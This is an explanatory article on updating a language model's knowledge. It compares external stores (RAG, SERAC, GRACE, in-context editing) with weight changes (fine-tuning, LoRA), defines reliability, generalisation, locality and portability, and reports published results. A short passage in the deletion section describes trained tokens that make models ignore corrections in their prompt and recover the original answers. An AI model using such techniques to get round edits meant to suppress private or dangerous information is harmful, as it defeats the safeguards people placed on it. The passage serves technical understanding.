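# Retrieval-based and parameter-based methods for updating a language model's knowledge

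## What it means to update a model's knowledge, and how success is measured

Knowledge updating means getting a trained language model to answer correctly about facts that changed or emerged after its training ended. One broad approach is to leave the model unchanged, keep new facts in an external store, and have a search component retrieve them when needed. The other is to change the model itself so that it gives the new answers without retrieving anything. Researchers disagree about which approach damages the model less and which leaves it better able to use the new facts.

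A language model takes in text and continues it, one word or part of a word at a time. Its output depends partly on its weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer repeatedly adjusts during training until the model predicts well how the documents in a huge collection continue. The facts the model can recall are spread across these weights. No single weight stores the fact that Oslo is the capital of Norway, so nobody can open the file and correct a fact the way an editor corrects an encyclopedia.

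The output also depends on the prompt, the text the model receives when it is used. The prompt contains the user's question and often much more, such as standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt), today's date, or a web page that a search tool has just found. A prompt lasts for one conversation and does not change the weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next.

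### The training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date at which its document collection ends, so later events cannot have affected its weights. For example, Andy Burnham became UK prime minister on 20 July 2026, according to the British government's page about him, *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP*. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists training data ending in June 2026 and a release date of 1 September, so the model's knowledge of who governs Britain was already six weeks out of date at release. OpenAI's equivalent page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an earlier cutoff of 30 April. If asked who the prime minister is without any other information, either model will most likely name Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer.

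In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) collected changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked five models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters (weights) questions about these changes. All five did worse on facts from 2023 and 2024 than on older ones.

A model's training cutoff is less sharp than a single date suggests. Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026) compares the system prompts Anthropic published for the two models. The Opus 4.6 prompt stated that Donald Trump is the current president and took office on 20 January 2025. According to Willison, the model would otherwise deny this, because of its cutoff and because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Yet Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the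 end of that model's training data, seven months after the inauguration. The line may have been left over from an earlier model, or the training data may have held too few documents about the second presidency to outweigh years of older ones, since people keep writing about an event long after it happens.

### Two places for a new fact

A fact can go in the prompt or in the weights, as the line about Trump also shows. Anthropic included the line in the prompt for Opus 4.6 but dropped it for Opus 4.7, a newer model whose training data run to January 2026, so the answer now has to come from the weights. Thede and colleagues point out that full retraining costs far too much to repeat every time a government changes, and research on updating mostly looks for less expensive ways to get new facts into the prompt or the weights.

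External-memory methods leave the model's weights unchanged, store new facts outside them and fetch the relevant ones when the model is asked a question. The best known is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of texts and puts the closest matches in the prompt. SERAC, an editing method from 2022, checks each question against a list of stored corrections. Parameter-based methods put the new fact into weights, either the model's own or weights added to it. They include fine-tuning, which is further training on new material; LoRA, which trains a small addition to frozen weights; MEND, which uses a second network to compute the weight change; and WISE, which keeps its edits in a separate set of weights.

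Researchers differ on which methods count as parameter-based. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists four families: methods that locate and edit the weights behind a fact, methods that train an editor to make the change, methods that add parameters, and external memories. Thede and colleagues classify WISE as an external memory, presumably because it leaves the original weights unchanged. But WISE's memory consists of weights, so it is parameter-based if methods are classified by where they store the fact.

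Outside developers often can't choose between the two places. OpenAI offers web search with GPT-6 Astra but not fine-tuning, so anyone who wants that model to name Burnham has to get his name into the prompt.

### Four questions about one fact

An edit is one requested change to a model's output about a fact. Researchers usually write the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and the edit replaces the object. For example, (United Kingdom, prime minister, Keir Starmer) becomes (United Kingdom, prime minister, Andy Burnham). Ren and colleagues give the example of changing Barack Obama's birthplace from Hawaii to Kenya. This edit is counterfactual, meaning that it inserts a false fact. Experimenters like counterfactual edits because the model cannot have learned the new answer beforehand, so if it gives that answer, the edit must be the cause.

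An experimenter doesn't learn much by asking the edited question again. The model might have learned a fixed response to that exact wording, or it might now name Burnham whenever the words "prime minister" appear. Four questions together are a better test.

| Question | Right answer | Answer from a model without the update | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the UK prime minister? | Andy Burnham | Keir Starmer | Reliability |
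| Who leads the British government? | Andy Burnham | Keir Starmer | Generalisation |
| Who was prime minister in 2020? | Boris Johnson | Boris Johnson | Locality |
| Which university did the prime minister attend? | Cambridge | Leeds or Oxford | Portability |

The rewording is fair because the government's page on Burnham describes the prime minister as the leader of His Majesty's Government. The official list *Past Prime Ministers* shows Boris Johnson in office from 2019 to 2022, so he is the answer for 2020. A question about 2022 would have three defensible answers, because the same list shows three people in office during that year.

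The University of Cambridge lists Burnham among its English students, at Fitzwilliam College in 1988. Starmer studied law at Leeds and then took a postgraduate degree at Oxford, according to *The Rt Hon Sir Keir Starmer KCB KC MP*. Because they attended different universities, a wrong answer to the university question is informative. If the model answers Leeds, its reasoning probably still uses the old fact, even if it answers Burnham when asked directly.

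### The four measures

The definitions below follow Ren and colleagues, with slightly simpler notation. The model is $f^0$ before any edits and $f^t$ after $t$ edits. The edited model gives answer $y$ probability $f^t(y \mid x)$ after prompt $x$, and its most probable answer is $\arg\max_{y'} f^t(y' \mid x)$. $E_t$ is the list of edits so far, each a question $x$ with its new answer $y$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

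Reliability is how often the model gives the new answer to the question it was edited on:

$$\text{Reliability} = \operatorname*{mean}_{(x,y)\in E_t} \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_{y'} f^t(y' \mid x) = y\big]$$

The score is the share of edits that the model gets right, so it is either 0 or 1 when Burnham is the only edit.

The formula doesn't specify how to obtain the model's top answer, and the method can considerably affect measured success. The strict method lets the model write freely. A laxer one, teacher forcing, supplies the correct answer piece by piece and checks whether the model predicts each next piece. A model that would have written "Keir Starmer" can then get credit for predicting "Burnham" after being given "Andy". Ren and colleagues cite earlier work that found such evaluations misleading.

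Generalisation is how often the model gives the new answer when the question is reworded. The formula is the same, but the average runs over $N(E_t)$, a set of paraphrases of the edited questions:

$$\text{Generalisation} = \operatorname*{mean}_{(x,y)\in N(E_t)} \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_{y'} f^t(y' \mid x) = y\big]$$

Thede and colleagues use a language model to write two kinds of paraphrase: direct rewordings of each question, and versions in the voice of a character such as a detective or a pirate. The character versions differ more from the wording of the edit, so memorised phrasing is less useful for answering them.

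Locality is how far answers to unrelated questions stay as they were. Here $O(E_t)$ is a set of questions that the edits should not affect:

$$\text{Locality} = \operatorname*{mean}_{(x,y)\in O(E_t)} \mathbb{1}\big[f^t(y \mid x) = f^0(y \mid x)\big]$$

Locality compares the edited model with the original model, regardless of whether the original was correct. If the original wrongly named Theresa May as prime minister in 2020, a perfectly local edit preserves the mistake. Read literally, the equation also requires the probability to stay identical, but almost any change to the weights will alter it slightly. A workable test is whether the top answer stays the same.

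A locality test is also easier to do well on when its questions are unrelated to the edit, because an edit about Burnham will rarely change the model's answer about the boiling point of water. Thede and colleagues therefore pair each changed fact with a similar one that has a different answer; the 2020 question is an example. Similar questions can still miss more general damage, such as a loss of skill at arithmetic, so Ren and colleagues also test their edited models on mathematics problems.

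Portability is how often the model answers correctly when the answer follows from the new fact. With $D(E_t)$ for questions of that kind:

$$\text{Portability} = \operatorname*{mean}_{(x,y)\in D(E_t)} \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_{y'} f^t(y' \mid x) = y\big]$$

Ren and colleagues include other names for the same thing, causal consequences, and reversed relations ("Which office does Andy Burnham hold?"). The university question is a multi-hop question, which requires chaining two or more facts. Here the model must combine the new fact that Burnham holds the office with the decades-old fact that he attended Cambridge. The question doesn't mention Burnham, so the model has to identify him itself.

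Thede and colleagues also build two-step questions that leave out the middle term. One relies on the facts that podcasts are named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod, but doesn't mention the iPod. In their test, both facts come from the updates, so the model has already received them. In the Burnham example, the second fact has to be in the weights already. A model that cannot say where Andy Burnham studied will fail the university question however well the edit worked, so a fair test first checks whether the model can answer that.

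### One edit, many edits

Single editing changes one fact, and batch editing changes several in one operation. Sequential editing applies edits one after another to the same model without resetting it, and each step may be a single edit or a batch. Sequential editing is the realistic setting, because facts keep changing. A model in service throughout 2022 would have needed two edits for the British prime minister alone, from Johnson to Liz Truss and from Truss to Rishi Sunak. The Wikidata benchmark of Thede and colleagues gives an idea of the scale, with 506,035 question-answer pairs from February to July 2024 in eight successive batches. The widely used CounterFact test set has about 20,000.

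Sequential editing raises a question that a single edit cannot, namely whether the Burnham edit still works after the next thousand. Retention is how well earlier edits and original knowledge survive later edits. For the earlier edits it is reliability once more, measured with the newest model on older material. If $U_{<b}$ is everything in the batches before batch $b$, and $f^b$ is the model after that batch:

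$$\text{Retention of edits} = \operatorname*{mean}_{(x,y)\in U_{<b}} \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_{y'} f^b(y' \mid x) = y\big]$$

To test whether the model has kept its original knowledge, the experimenter repeats the locality and general-ability tests late in the sequence of edits. The count of retained edits must exclude any that a later edit replaces, since a model that still names Truss as UK prime minister after the Sunak edit has kept an outdated answer.

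Reliability and retention are easy to confuse in published results. Ren and colleagues test the final model on all the edits made to it and average the reliability scores. A low average could mean that the edits failed initially or that later edits undid them. Testing each edit immediately after it is made and again at the end distinguishes these cases.

### Two meanings of "integrated"

People who compare updating methods often ask whether the model has integrated the new fact, but "integrated" can mean two things. It can mean that the model combines the fact with others. For example, a model updated with the fact that Burnham is prime minister would answer "Cambridge" when asked which university the prime minister attended. It can also mean that the model treats the fact as true. Such a model keeps saying that Burnham is prime minister when a user objects that Starmer won the last election,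 and it does not present the claim as an error or fiction.

Either can occur without the other. Someone reading a detective novel can work out who had the key to the library without believing that there was a murder. A model given "suppose that the prime minister is Andy Burnham" could likewise infer that the prime minister went to Cambridge while treating the premise as make-believe. Another model might keep answering "Burnham" however hard it is challenged, yet still answer "Leeds" when asked which university the prime minister attended. Portability covers the first meaning, but none of the four measures covers the second. Reliability comes closest, but it records one answer to one question and doesn't test whether the model would keep that answer when challenged.

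Developers seem to have the second meaning in mind when they write system prompts. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains a notice about US export controls that led the company to suspend access to two of its models in June 2026. The notice explains that these events came after the model's training data, and it instructs the model to confirm them and not deny the suspension. Whoever wrote the instruction presumably thought that stating the fact alone might not be enough, though this doesn't show how the model would behave without the instruction.

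Counterfactual edits make the second meaning awkward to test. The training text repeatedly contradicts the claim that Obama was born in Kenya, so a model that resists the edit is, in a sense, doing well. The claim that Burnham is prime minister conflicts much less with the old text, which describes a time when someone else held the office. Experiments with false facts may therefore understate how readily a model accepts true ones.

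### The common view

Thede and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that editing methods lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skills caused by training on new material, when edits are numerous or sequential. They also report that RAG handles multi-hop reasoning poorly and requires more computation to answer each question. Findings like these have led to a common, neat view that external stores preserve old knowledge better than weight changes do but integrate new facts less well.

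The claim that weight changes integrate knowledge better needs separate evidence, because showing that stores have weaknesses does not show that weight changes avoid them. Much of the claim's appeal is intuitive, since a fact inside the weights sits among all the other facts and it seems the model should be able to connect them. Ren and colleagues think that weight editing has attracted so much attention partly because it looks more principled and adds no overhead when the model answers a question, and they warn that these advantages can mislead.

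This picture makes testable predictions about the Burnham example. A model with an external store should name Burnham as the current prime minister and still name Johnson for 2020, but have trouble identifying the university the current prime minister attended. A model with edited weights should be able to answer Cambridge, but as the edits accumulate, it should start to get the 2020 question wrong.

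## How external-memory methods work

When someone asks a question, an external-memory method checks whether anything in its store is relevant and, if so, uses it to produce an answer. SERAC, GRACE and RAG use different components to produce that answer, and this largely determines whether the method can combine a new fact with the model's existing knowledge.

### SERAC

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, a wrapper around an existing model, called the base model. The wrapper has three parts. The edit store is a list of plain-text corrections, such as "Who is the UK prime minister? Andy Burnham". The scope classifier is a small network that estimates the probability that a given stored edit affects the answer to a given question. The counterfactual model is a small language model that answers the question as if the edit were true.

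Suppose the store holds three edits: the Burnham edit, a correction about a football transfer and a correction about a company's chief executive. Someone asks "Who leads the British government?", and the classifier gives the edits scores of 0.94, 0.02 and 0.05. SERAC compares the highest score with a threshold of 0.5. Because 0.94 is above the threshold, SERAC gives the counterfactual model the Burnham edit followed by the question, and returns that model's answer without using the base model. If all three scores had been below 0.5, SERAC would have sent the question unchanged to the base model.

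In symbols, let $s(e,x)$ be the classifier's score for edit $e$ and question $x$, let $c(e,x)$ be the counterfactual model's answer, and let $f(x)$ stand for a model's answer to $x$. With $E_t$ as the list of edits so far and $f^0$ as the base model:

$$f^t(x) = \begin{cases} f^0(x) & \text{if } s(e^*,x) < 0.5 \\ c(e^*,x) & \text{if } s(e^*,x) \ge 0.5 \end{cases} \qquad \text{where } e^* = \arg\max_{e \in E_t} s(e,x)$$

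SERAC passes only the best-matching edit, $e^*$, to the counterfactual model. This stops edits from interfering with each other, but it also prevents SERAC from answering a question that depends on two of them.

Mitchell and colleagues tried two kinds of classifier. The first, which needs less computation, turns the edit and the question into points in space and uses the negative squared distance between them as the logarithm of the score. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of about 0.83, so each edit in effect applies to every question within that distance. The second processes the two texts together. It is better at telling apart statements that differ only in a number, such as 105,000 and 111,000 deaths, but it has to run once for every stored edit.

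Both small models need training before the first edit. The training data are example edits, each with in-scope questions $x_{\text{in}}$, whose answers the edit affects, and out-of-scope questions $x_{\text{out}}$, whose answers should stay the same. The classifier learns to score in-scope questions near 1 and out-of-scope questions near 0 by minimising

$$-\operatorname{mean}\big[\log s(e, x_{\text{in}}) + \log\big(1 - s(e, x_{\text{out}})\big)\big]$$

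This quantity is close to zero when the classifier is confidently right and very large when it is confidently wrong. The counterfactual model learns separately, and from in-scope questions only. Its training raises the probability it gives to the right answer $y_{\text{in}}$ when the edit comes before the question, by minimising

$$-\operatorname{mean}\,\log p_c(y_{\text{in}} \mid e, x_{\text{in}})$$

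Neither step involves the base model, so the same trained pair can work with several base models. Adding an edit later only requires adding a line of text to the store, with no further training.

### SERAC's original results

Mitchell and colleagues measured edit success, the share of in-scope questions that the edited system answers correctly, and drawdown, the share of out-of-scope questions on which its answer differs from the base model's. Drawdown therefore equals one minus locality.

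The main base model was T5-large (770 million parameters), and the counterfactual model was T5-small. The basic question-answering test used rewordings of the edits as in-scope questions and random other questions as out-of-scope ones. A harder version added true-or-false questions, reversed questions ("Where is Boris Johnson the PM?") and out-of-scope questions that resemble the edit. In a fact-checking test, the edits were statements from recent Wikipedia revisions, and BERT-base, a small classifier, was tested on judging related claims. Each cell below gives edit success followed by drawdown, with ten edits active at once.

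| Test | SERAC | MEND | Plain lookup | Base model with the edit in its prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.986 / 0.009 | 0.823 / 0.187 | 0.944 / 0.051 | 0.487 / 0.030 |
| Harder questions | 0.913 / 0.028 | 0.478 / 0.255 | 0.515 / 0.132 | 0.278 / 0.027 |
| Fact-checking | 0.877 / 0.051 | 0.598 / 0.021 | 0.565 / 0.010 | 0.627 / 0.010 |

Plain lookup returns the stored answer when a question is similar enough to a stored one. It scores 0.944 on the basic test, so that test requires little more than recognising a paraphrase. SERAC's main advantage is on the harder questions, where repeating the stored answer is often wrong. SERAC also handled edits that weren't about facts. After an instruction to be negative about bananas, a 90-million-parameter chatbot's replies changed from expressing love for them to calling them too sweet.

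These experiments tested at most 75 edits. SERAC's scores barely changed at that number, while MEND's drawdown exceeded its edit success. The Wikidata benchmark of Thede and colleagues is far larger, with half a million changes. Storage wouldn't be the obstacle at that scale, since edits take about 3 kilobytes each, or roughly 1.5 gigabytes in total.

Because the parts are separate, Mitchell and colleagues could also see which one caused the errors. On the harder in-scope questions, the classifier was right 85.5% of the time and the counterfactual model 98.7%. They concluded that the main difficulty is deciding whether a question is in scope, not reasoning about the edit. But most of that reasoning needs only the edit itself. For example, a small model can use the text "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson" to say where Johnson is prime minister without knowing anything else about Britain.

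### GRACE

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) describes GRACE, a method that puts the store inside the model. A language model processes a prompt in layers. Each layer receives lists of numbers, called activations, and passes new ones to the next layer. GRACE wraps one of these layers and keeps a table of entries, each with a key, a value and a radius. The key is the activation that reached the layer when the model got the edited question wrong. The value replaces the layer's output whenever a question's activation falls within the radius of the key.

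Let $a$ be the incoming activation, $L(a)$ the layer's normal output, and $k_i$, $v_i$ and $r_i$ the key, value and radius of the nearest entry. The layer then outputs

$$\begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } \lVert a - k_i \rVert < r_i \\ L(a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To make an edit, GRACE saves the activation as a key and adjusts the value over 100 small training steps until the remaining layers turn it into the desired answer. The model's weights stay fixed. Because the values are trained, *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) groups GRACE with methods that add parameters. GRACE still behaves like a store, because each value is used only when a question matches its key.

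When a new edit falls close to an existing entry that already gives the right answer, GRACE enlarges that entry's radius to cover the new question. If the existing entry gives a different answer, GRACE adds a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. Because nearby edits with the same answer can share an entry, GRACE needed only 137 keys for 1,000 edits to a 60-million-parameter T5 model. A larger starting radius catches more rewordings but also more unrelated questions.

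### Text that the base model reads

RAG stores text, as SERAC does, but the base model itself produces the answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the name for a system that searched Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. A retriever turns the question and every passage into vectors and picks the passages whose vectors match the question's best, usually five or ten. A generator, in this case the 400-million-parameter model BART, then receives the question together with a passage. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer $y$ is a weighted average over the passages $z$:

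$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top } k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

The first factor is the retriever's weight for the passage, and the second is the generator's probability for the answer after reading it.

Lewis and colleagues updated this system by replacing the whole store. They listed 82 political offices whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked the system who held each one. With the 2016 Wikipedia, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 Wikipedia, 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the store and the question came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. The weights were the same in every run, so the change in answers came from the store.

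In-context editing also uses the prompt, but supplies a single correction instead of encyclopedia passages. In *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a new fact along with 32 worked examples of how to treat new facts. Some examples copy the new answer, some apply it to a reworded question, and some keep the old answer to a neighbouring question that the fact doesn't affect. Given only the new fact, the model preferred the original answer on 37.9% of neighbouring questions, down from 83.2% before the edit. Adding the examples raised this to 77.0%. Without the examples that keep the old answer, the figure fell to 11.5%, because the model applied the new answer almost everywhere.

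A prompt of this kind is long, and the model has to process it again for every question. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) proposes replacing it with a few trained tokens that have the same effect. Zheng and colleagues also tested one fact at a time and assumed that the relevant fact was already available. To handle more facts, they suggest storing them and retrieving the right one, which would make their method a form of RAG. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against merging in-context editing with RAG, because RAG supplements a model's knowledge while in-context editing overwrites particular facts. The two differ in purpose, but in both, the model's weights still contain the old answer, and text in the prompt has to outweigh it.

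A model doesn't always use an edit placed in its prompt. In Mitchell and colleagues' experiments, T5-large answered only 48.7% of in-scope questions correctly this way, even though SERAC's own classifier had selected the edit. This was a good reason to train a separate model for the job. Later models are better at using such text. In *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) stored edits as short notes and gave the relevant ones to FLAN-T5, a version of T5 with extra training in following instructions. After 1,024 edits, it answered 96.9% of in-scope questions correctly. A T5 model without the extra training reached about half the overall score, mostly because irrelevant notes caused it to make mistakes.

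### The university question

The three designs handle the question "Which university did the current British prime minister attend?" differently. The store contains the fact that Burnham is prime minister, and the base model learned in training that Burnham went to Cambridge.

In SERAC, the classifier has to match a question about universities to an edit about a political office. If it doesn't, the base model answers alone and probably names one of Starmer's universities. If the classifier does find the match, the counterfactual model receives the edit saying that Burnham is prime minister, but the information about where he studied is in the base model, which SERAC has bypassed. T5-small may contain a few facts about British politicians from its own training, and a developer could choose a larger counterfactual model. But to contain all the base model's knowledge, it would have to be about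 as large, and SERAC would lose much of its efficiency.

GRACE often fails to match a reworded question to the stored edit. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested it on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The model gave the new answer to only 36% of reworded questions after one edit and 8% after 1,000 edits, although it still answered 93% of the original questions correctly after 1,000 edits. The rewordings produced activations too far from the stored keys. Wang and colleagues suspect that in models of this type, distance between activations is a poor guide to similarity of meaning. A question about the prime minister's university differs even more from the edit than a rewording does, so it will probably miss the key and get the old answer. Even a match would hardly help, because GRACE trained the stored value to produce "Andy Burnham", not the name of a university. Hartvigsen and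 colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that if an edit changes the latest pandemic in the US from swine flu to COVID, the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic won't change.

In RAG, the base model receives a passage saying that Burnham is prime minister and can supply Cambridge from its own weights. Lewis and colleagues saw a simple case of this when their system wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway. A retrieved passage steered it towards "The Sun", and it then completed the title *The Sun Also Rises* without depending on the passage. BART could finish the title from those two words without a passage. The system also correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

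In-context editing outscored SERAC in two comparisons that each tested both methods on the same base model. Yao and colleagues edited GPT-J and asked questions that needed one further fact. SERAC answered 5.5% correctly and in-context editing 55.4%. On Llama 2, *EasyEdit* (2023) reports a much smaller gap, 57.8% against 67.6%. The tenfold difference between SERAC's two scores suggests that the set-up matters a great deal, perhaps including the size of the counterfactual model or how answers were marked.

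Having both facts available doesn't guarantee that the model will combine them. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024), in-context editing improved answers to multi-hop questions only marginally over the unedited model. The retriever can also fail, for example by fetching an old article about Starmer's student days, so some systems search in several steps. Still, these methods can work because they make both facts available to the model, whereas SERAC never gives the base model the new fact, and GRACE gives it a substitute activation that leads to one fixed answer.

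"Retrieval" thus covers designs that differ greatly in how well they can integrate facts. A low score for SERAC on questions like this one is evidence about its small counterfactual model, not about every method that keeps facts in a store.

### Why old knowledge survives

SERAC's edits can leave old knowledge intact because, when no edit scores 0.5 or more, the output is $f^0(x)$, the base model's original output. GRACE also returns the base model's original output when no key is close enough. Neither method changes the base model's weights, so damage can't build up in them, however many edits are made.

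This guarantee depends on the scope decision. If SERAC wrongly applies the Burnham edit to "Who was prime minister in 2020?", the counterfactual model will probably answer "Burnham". Mitchell and colleagues tested the counterfactual model on out-of-scope questions from the harder question-answering test. It answered 12.3% of the easy ones and 4.2% of the hard ones correctly, so a false match usually leads to a wrong answer.

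A growing store also creates more opportunities for false matches, since a single one is enough. If each of $n$ irrelevant edits has an independent probability $p$ of scoring above the threshold, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand and there are 1,000 edits, this comes to 63%. The true figure could be much lower because real errors aren't independent and tend to cluster around edits that resemble the question. Even so, how well the base model's knowledge is protected depends on the classifier's accuracy.

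Chen and colleagues found that SERAC's classifier often makes such errors when the question concerns the same subject as the edit, a weakness that easier locality tests would not reveal. For example, an edit about who is president of the US shouldn't affect a question about where the president lives. On questions of this type, SERAC kept only 33.1% of the base model's answers, compared with 89.3% when the question was about a different but similar subject. The classifier had apparently learned to look for little besides the subject's name. Chen and colleagues had trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, which is harsh but realistic. Training on more look-alike questions raised the same-subject score to 63.4%.

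SERAC's counterfactual model also failed in cases where the scope decision was right. After the edit "Who is the Prime Minister of UK? Boris Johnson", SERAC answered "Is it true that Boris Johnson is the Prime Minister of the UK?" with "Boris Johnson". It got all 512 yes-or-no questions of this form wrong.

Systems that put retrieved text in the prompt need a step that can withhold it. Otherwise, whatever the retriever finds goes into the prompt and can change answers to unrelated questions. In Yao and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, in-context editing left 59.2% of unrelated answers unchanged, compared with 99.9% for SERAC, though in-context editing did better on questions that needed a further fact. Chen and colleagues did well on both kinds of question by having FLAN-T5 first judge whether the notes can answer the question. If they can't, it answers again without them. This kept 96.8% of unrelated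 answers unchanged, compared with 24.5% when FLAN-T5 was given the notes and asked for an answer straight away. FLAN-T5 still has to decide whether the notes apply, as SERAC's classifier does, but it is a much larger model.

### Why deletion is exact

SERAC stores each edit as a separate entry in a list, and the formula depends on past edits only through that list. If someone deletes the Burnham edit, the system becomes identical to one that never received it. The order of the edits doesn't matter either, so someone can delete an edit without first undoing later ones.

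Someone has to delete outdated edits to keep a store current. A SERAC store updated after each change of UK prime minister in 2022 would hold one edit naming Liz Truss and another naming Rishi Sunak. Both match the question "Who is the UK prime minister?" about equally well, and the formula does not favour the newer one.

Deletion is a little less straightforward in the other designs. Hartvigsen and colleagues say that GRACE edits "can easily be undone", and emptying the table does restore the original model exactly. But one entry may serve several edits, and adding an entry can shrink its neighbour's radius, so undoing a single edit exactly requires a record of the table's earlier state. In RAG, deleting a passage removes that passage's influence completely, but a large collection may state the same fact in many other passages.

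Deletion removes only what the store added. The old fact stays in the base model's weights, and someone may be able to extract it even while the edit is active. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) describes special tokens, trained to make a model ignore the correction in its prompt, that recovered the original answer for more than 80% of in-context edits in several models. This is harmless when the old fact is the name of a former prime minister, but a private address or a dangerous recipe would also remain in the model, even if the external store changed what the model normally outputs.

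## How parameter-based methods work

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A matrix $W$ in one of the model's layers takes a list of numbers $u$, computed from the text so far, and turns it into another list, $Wu$. If an edit changes $W$ to $W + \Delta$, the output becomes

$$(W + \Delta)u = Wu + \Delta u$$

The model uses the same matrix for every question, so it adds $\Delta u$ whether the question is about Andy Burnham or the boiling point of water. A good edit makes $\Delta u$ large enough to change the answer when someone asks who the British prime minister is, and close to zero otherwise. Fine-tuning, LoRA, MEND, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit find such a $\Delta$ in different ways. WISE also decides whether to apply it to each question.

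### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning finds $\Delta$ by continuing the training that produced the model. Suppose the question is $x$ and the answer $y$ consists of $n$ tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training lowers the loss

$$\ell(W) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_W(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The loss is near zero when the model is almost certain of each correct token. The gradient, $\nabla \ell(W)$, lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and training moves every weight a small step the other way:

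$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \nabla \ell(W)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. After enough steps, the new fact is spread across all the weights that training adjusted and mixed with what they already encoded, so there is no separate entry that someone could later delete.

The loss depends only on the training text. If that text is "The UK prime minister is Andy Burnham", the loss falls just as far whether the model learns who holds the office or only learns to write "Andy Burnham" after those five words. A few passes over one sentence often teach the model only the wording. By then the loss is close to zero, so the gradient is tiny and further passes change little. Larger changes to the weights are more likely to make the model use the new fact when a question is worded differently, but they also affect answers that should stay the same.

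In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) found that fine-tuning a model on a single fact can fail to carry over to reworded prompts or can change the model's answers about similar subjects. They inserted counterfactual facts one at a time into GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. Fine-tuning with a limit on how far any weight could move succeeded on 99.1% of the edited prompts but only 48.7% of reworded ones. Without the limit, success on reworded prompts rose to 87.9%, but the model preferred the correct answer for only 40.4% of similar subjects that the edit shouldn't have affected, down from 78.1% before editing.

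One edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. After the limited fine-tuning, the model completed a sentence about Curie's collaborators by writing that they developed vaccines. But when the prompt was "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie", it still wrote about his discovery of radium.

Limiting weight changes is one safeguard against forgetting. Others are stopping training early, penalising changes in the model's answers to other questions, and mixing old training material with the new. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that mixing in old material protects unrelated answers better but doesn't fix the failures on reworded questions. Mixing also requires the original training data, which outside developers rarely have. Training on many varied documents about the fact addresses the wording problem more directly, because memorising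 one sentence then lowers the loss much less.

### LoRA

LoRA uses the same loss but restricts the form of $\Delta$. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original matrix and train two thin ones, $B$ and $A$, whose product is the change:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is small, often 8 or less. Hu and colleagues also multiply $BA$ by a constant, which has much the same effect as changing the step size.

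It helps to write the product out. With $b_i$ for the columns of $B$ and $a_i$ for the rows of $A$,

$$BAu = \sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i\,(a_i \cdot u)$$

Each $a_i$ is a pattern, and $a_i \cdot u$ measures how strongly the input $u$ matches it. Each $b_i$ is a response, which the layer adds to its output in proportion to the match. A rank-8 module has eight pattern-response pairs per matrix, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can use thousands.

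The saving is large. According to Wang and colleagues, one matrix in Llama 2 measures 11,008 by 4,096. Fine-tuning it fully would adjust 45,088,768 weights. LoRA with rank 8 trains

$$8 \times (11{,}008 + 4{,}096) = 120{,}832$$

weights, or about 0.27% as many. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two matrices per layer and reduced the file they had to save for each adapted model from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

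Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the model initially behaves as before. After training, a developer can add $BA$ to $W$, which makes the adapted model as fast as the original, and can later subtract it to recover $W$. LoRA can therefore be undone without a saved copy of the old weights, which ordinary fine-tuning requires. But the developer can only remove the module as a whole, so if it holds a thousand facts, the Burnham edit can't be removed on its own.

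The model can still forget correct answers when its original weights are frozen, because it adds $BAu$ for every question while the module is in use. "Who was prime minister in 2020?" produces an input similar to that of "Who is the prime minister?", so it probably gets a similar addition. The module's small rank limits how many kinds of change it can make, which may reduce forgetting.

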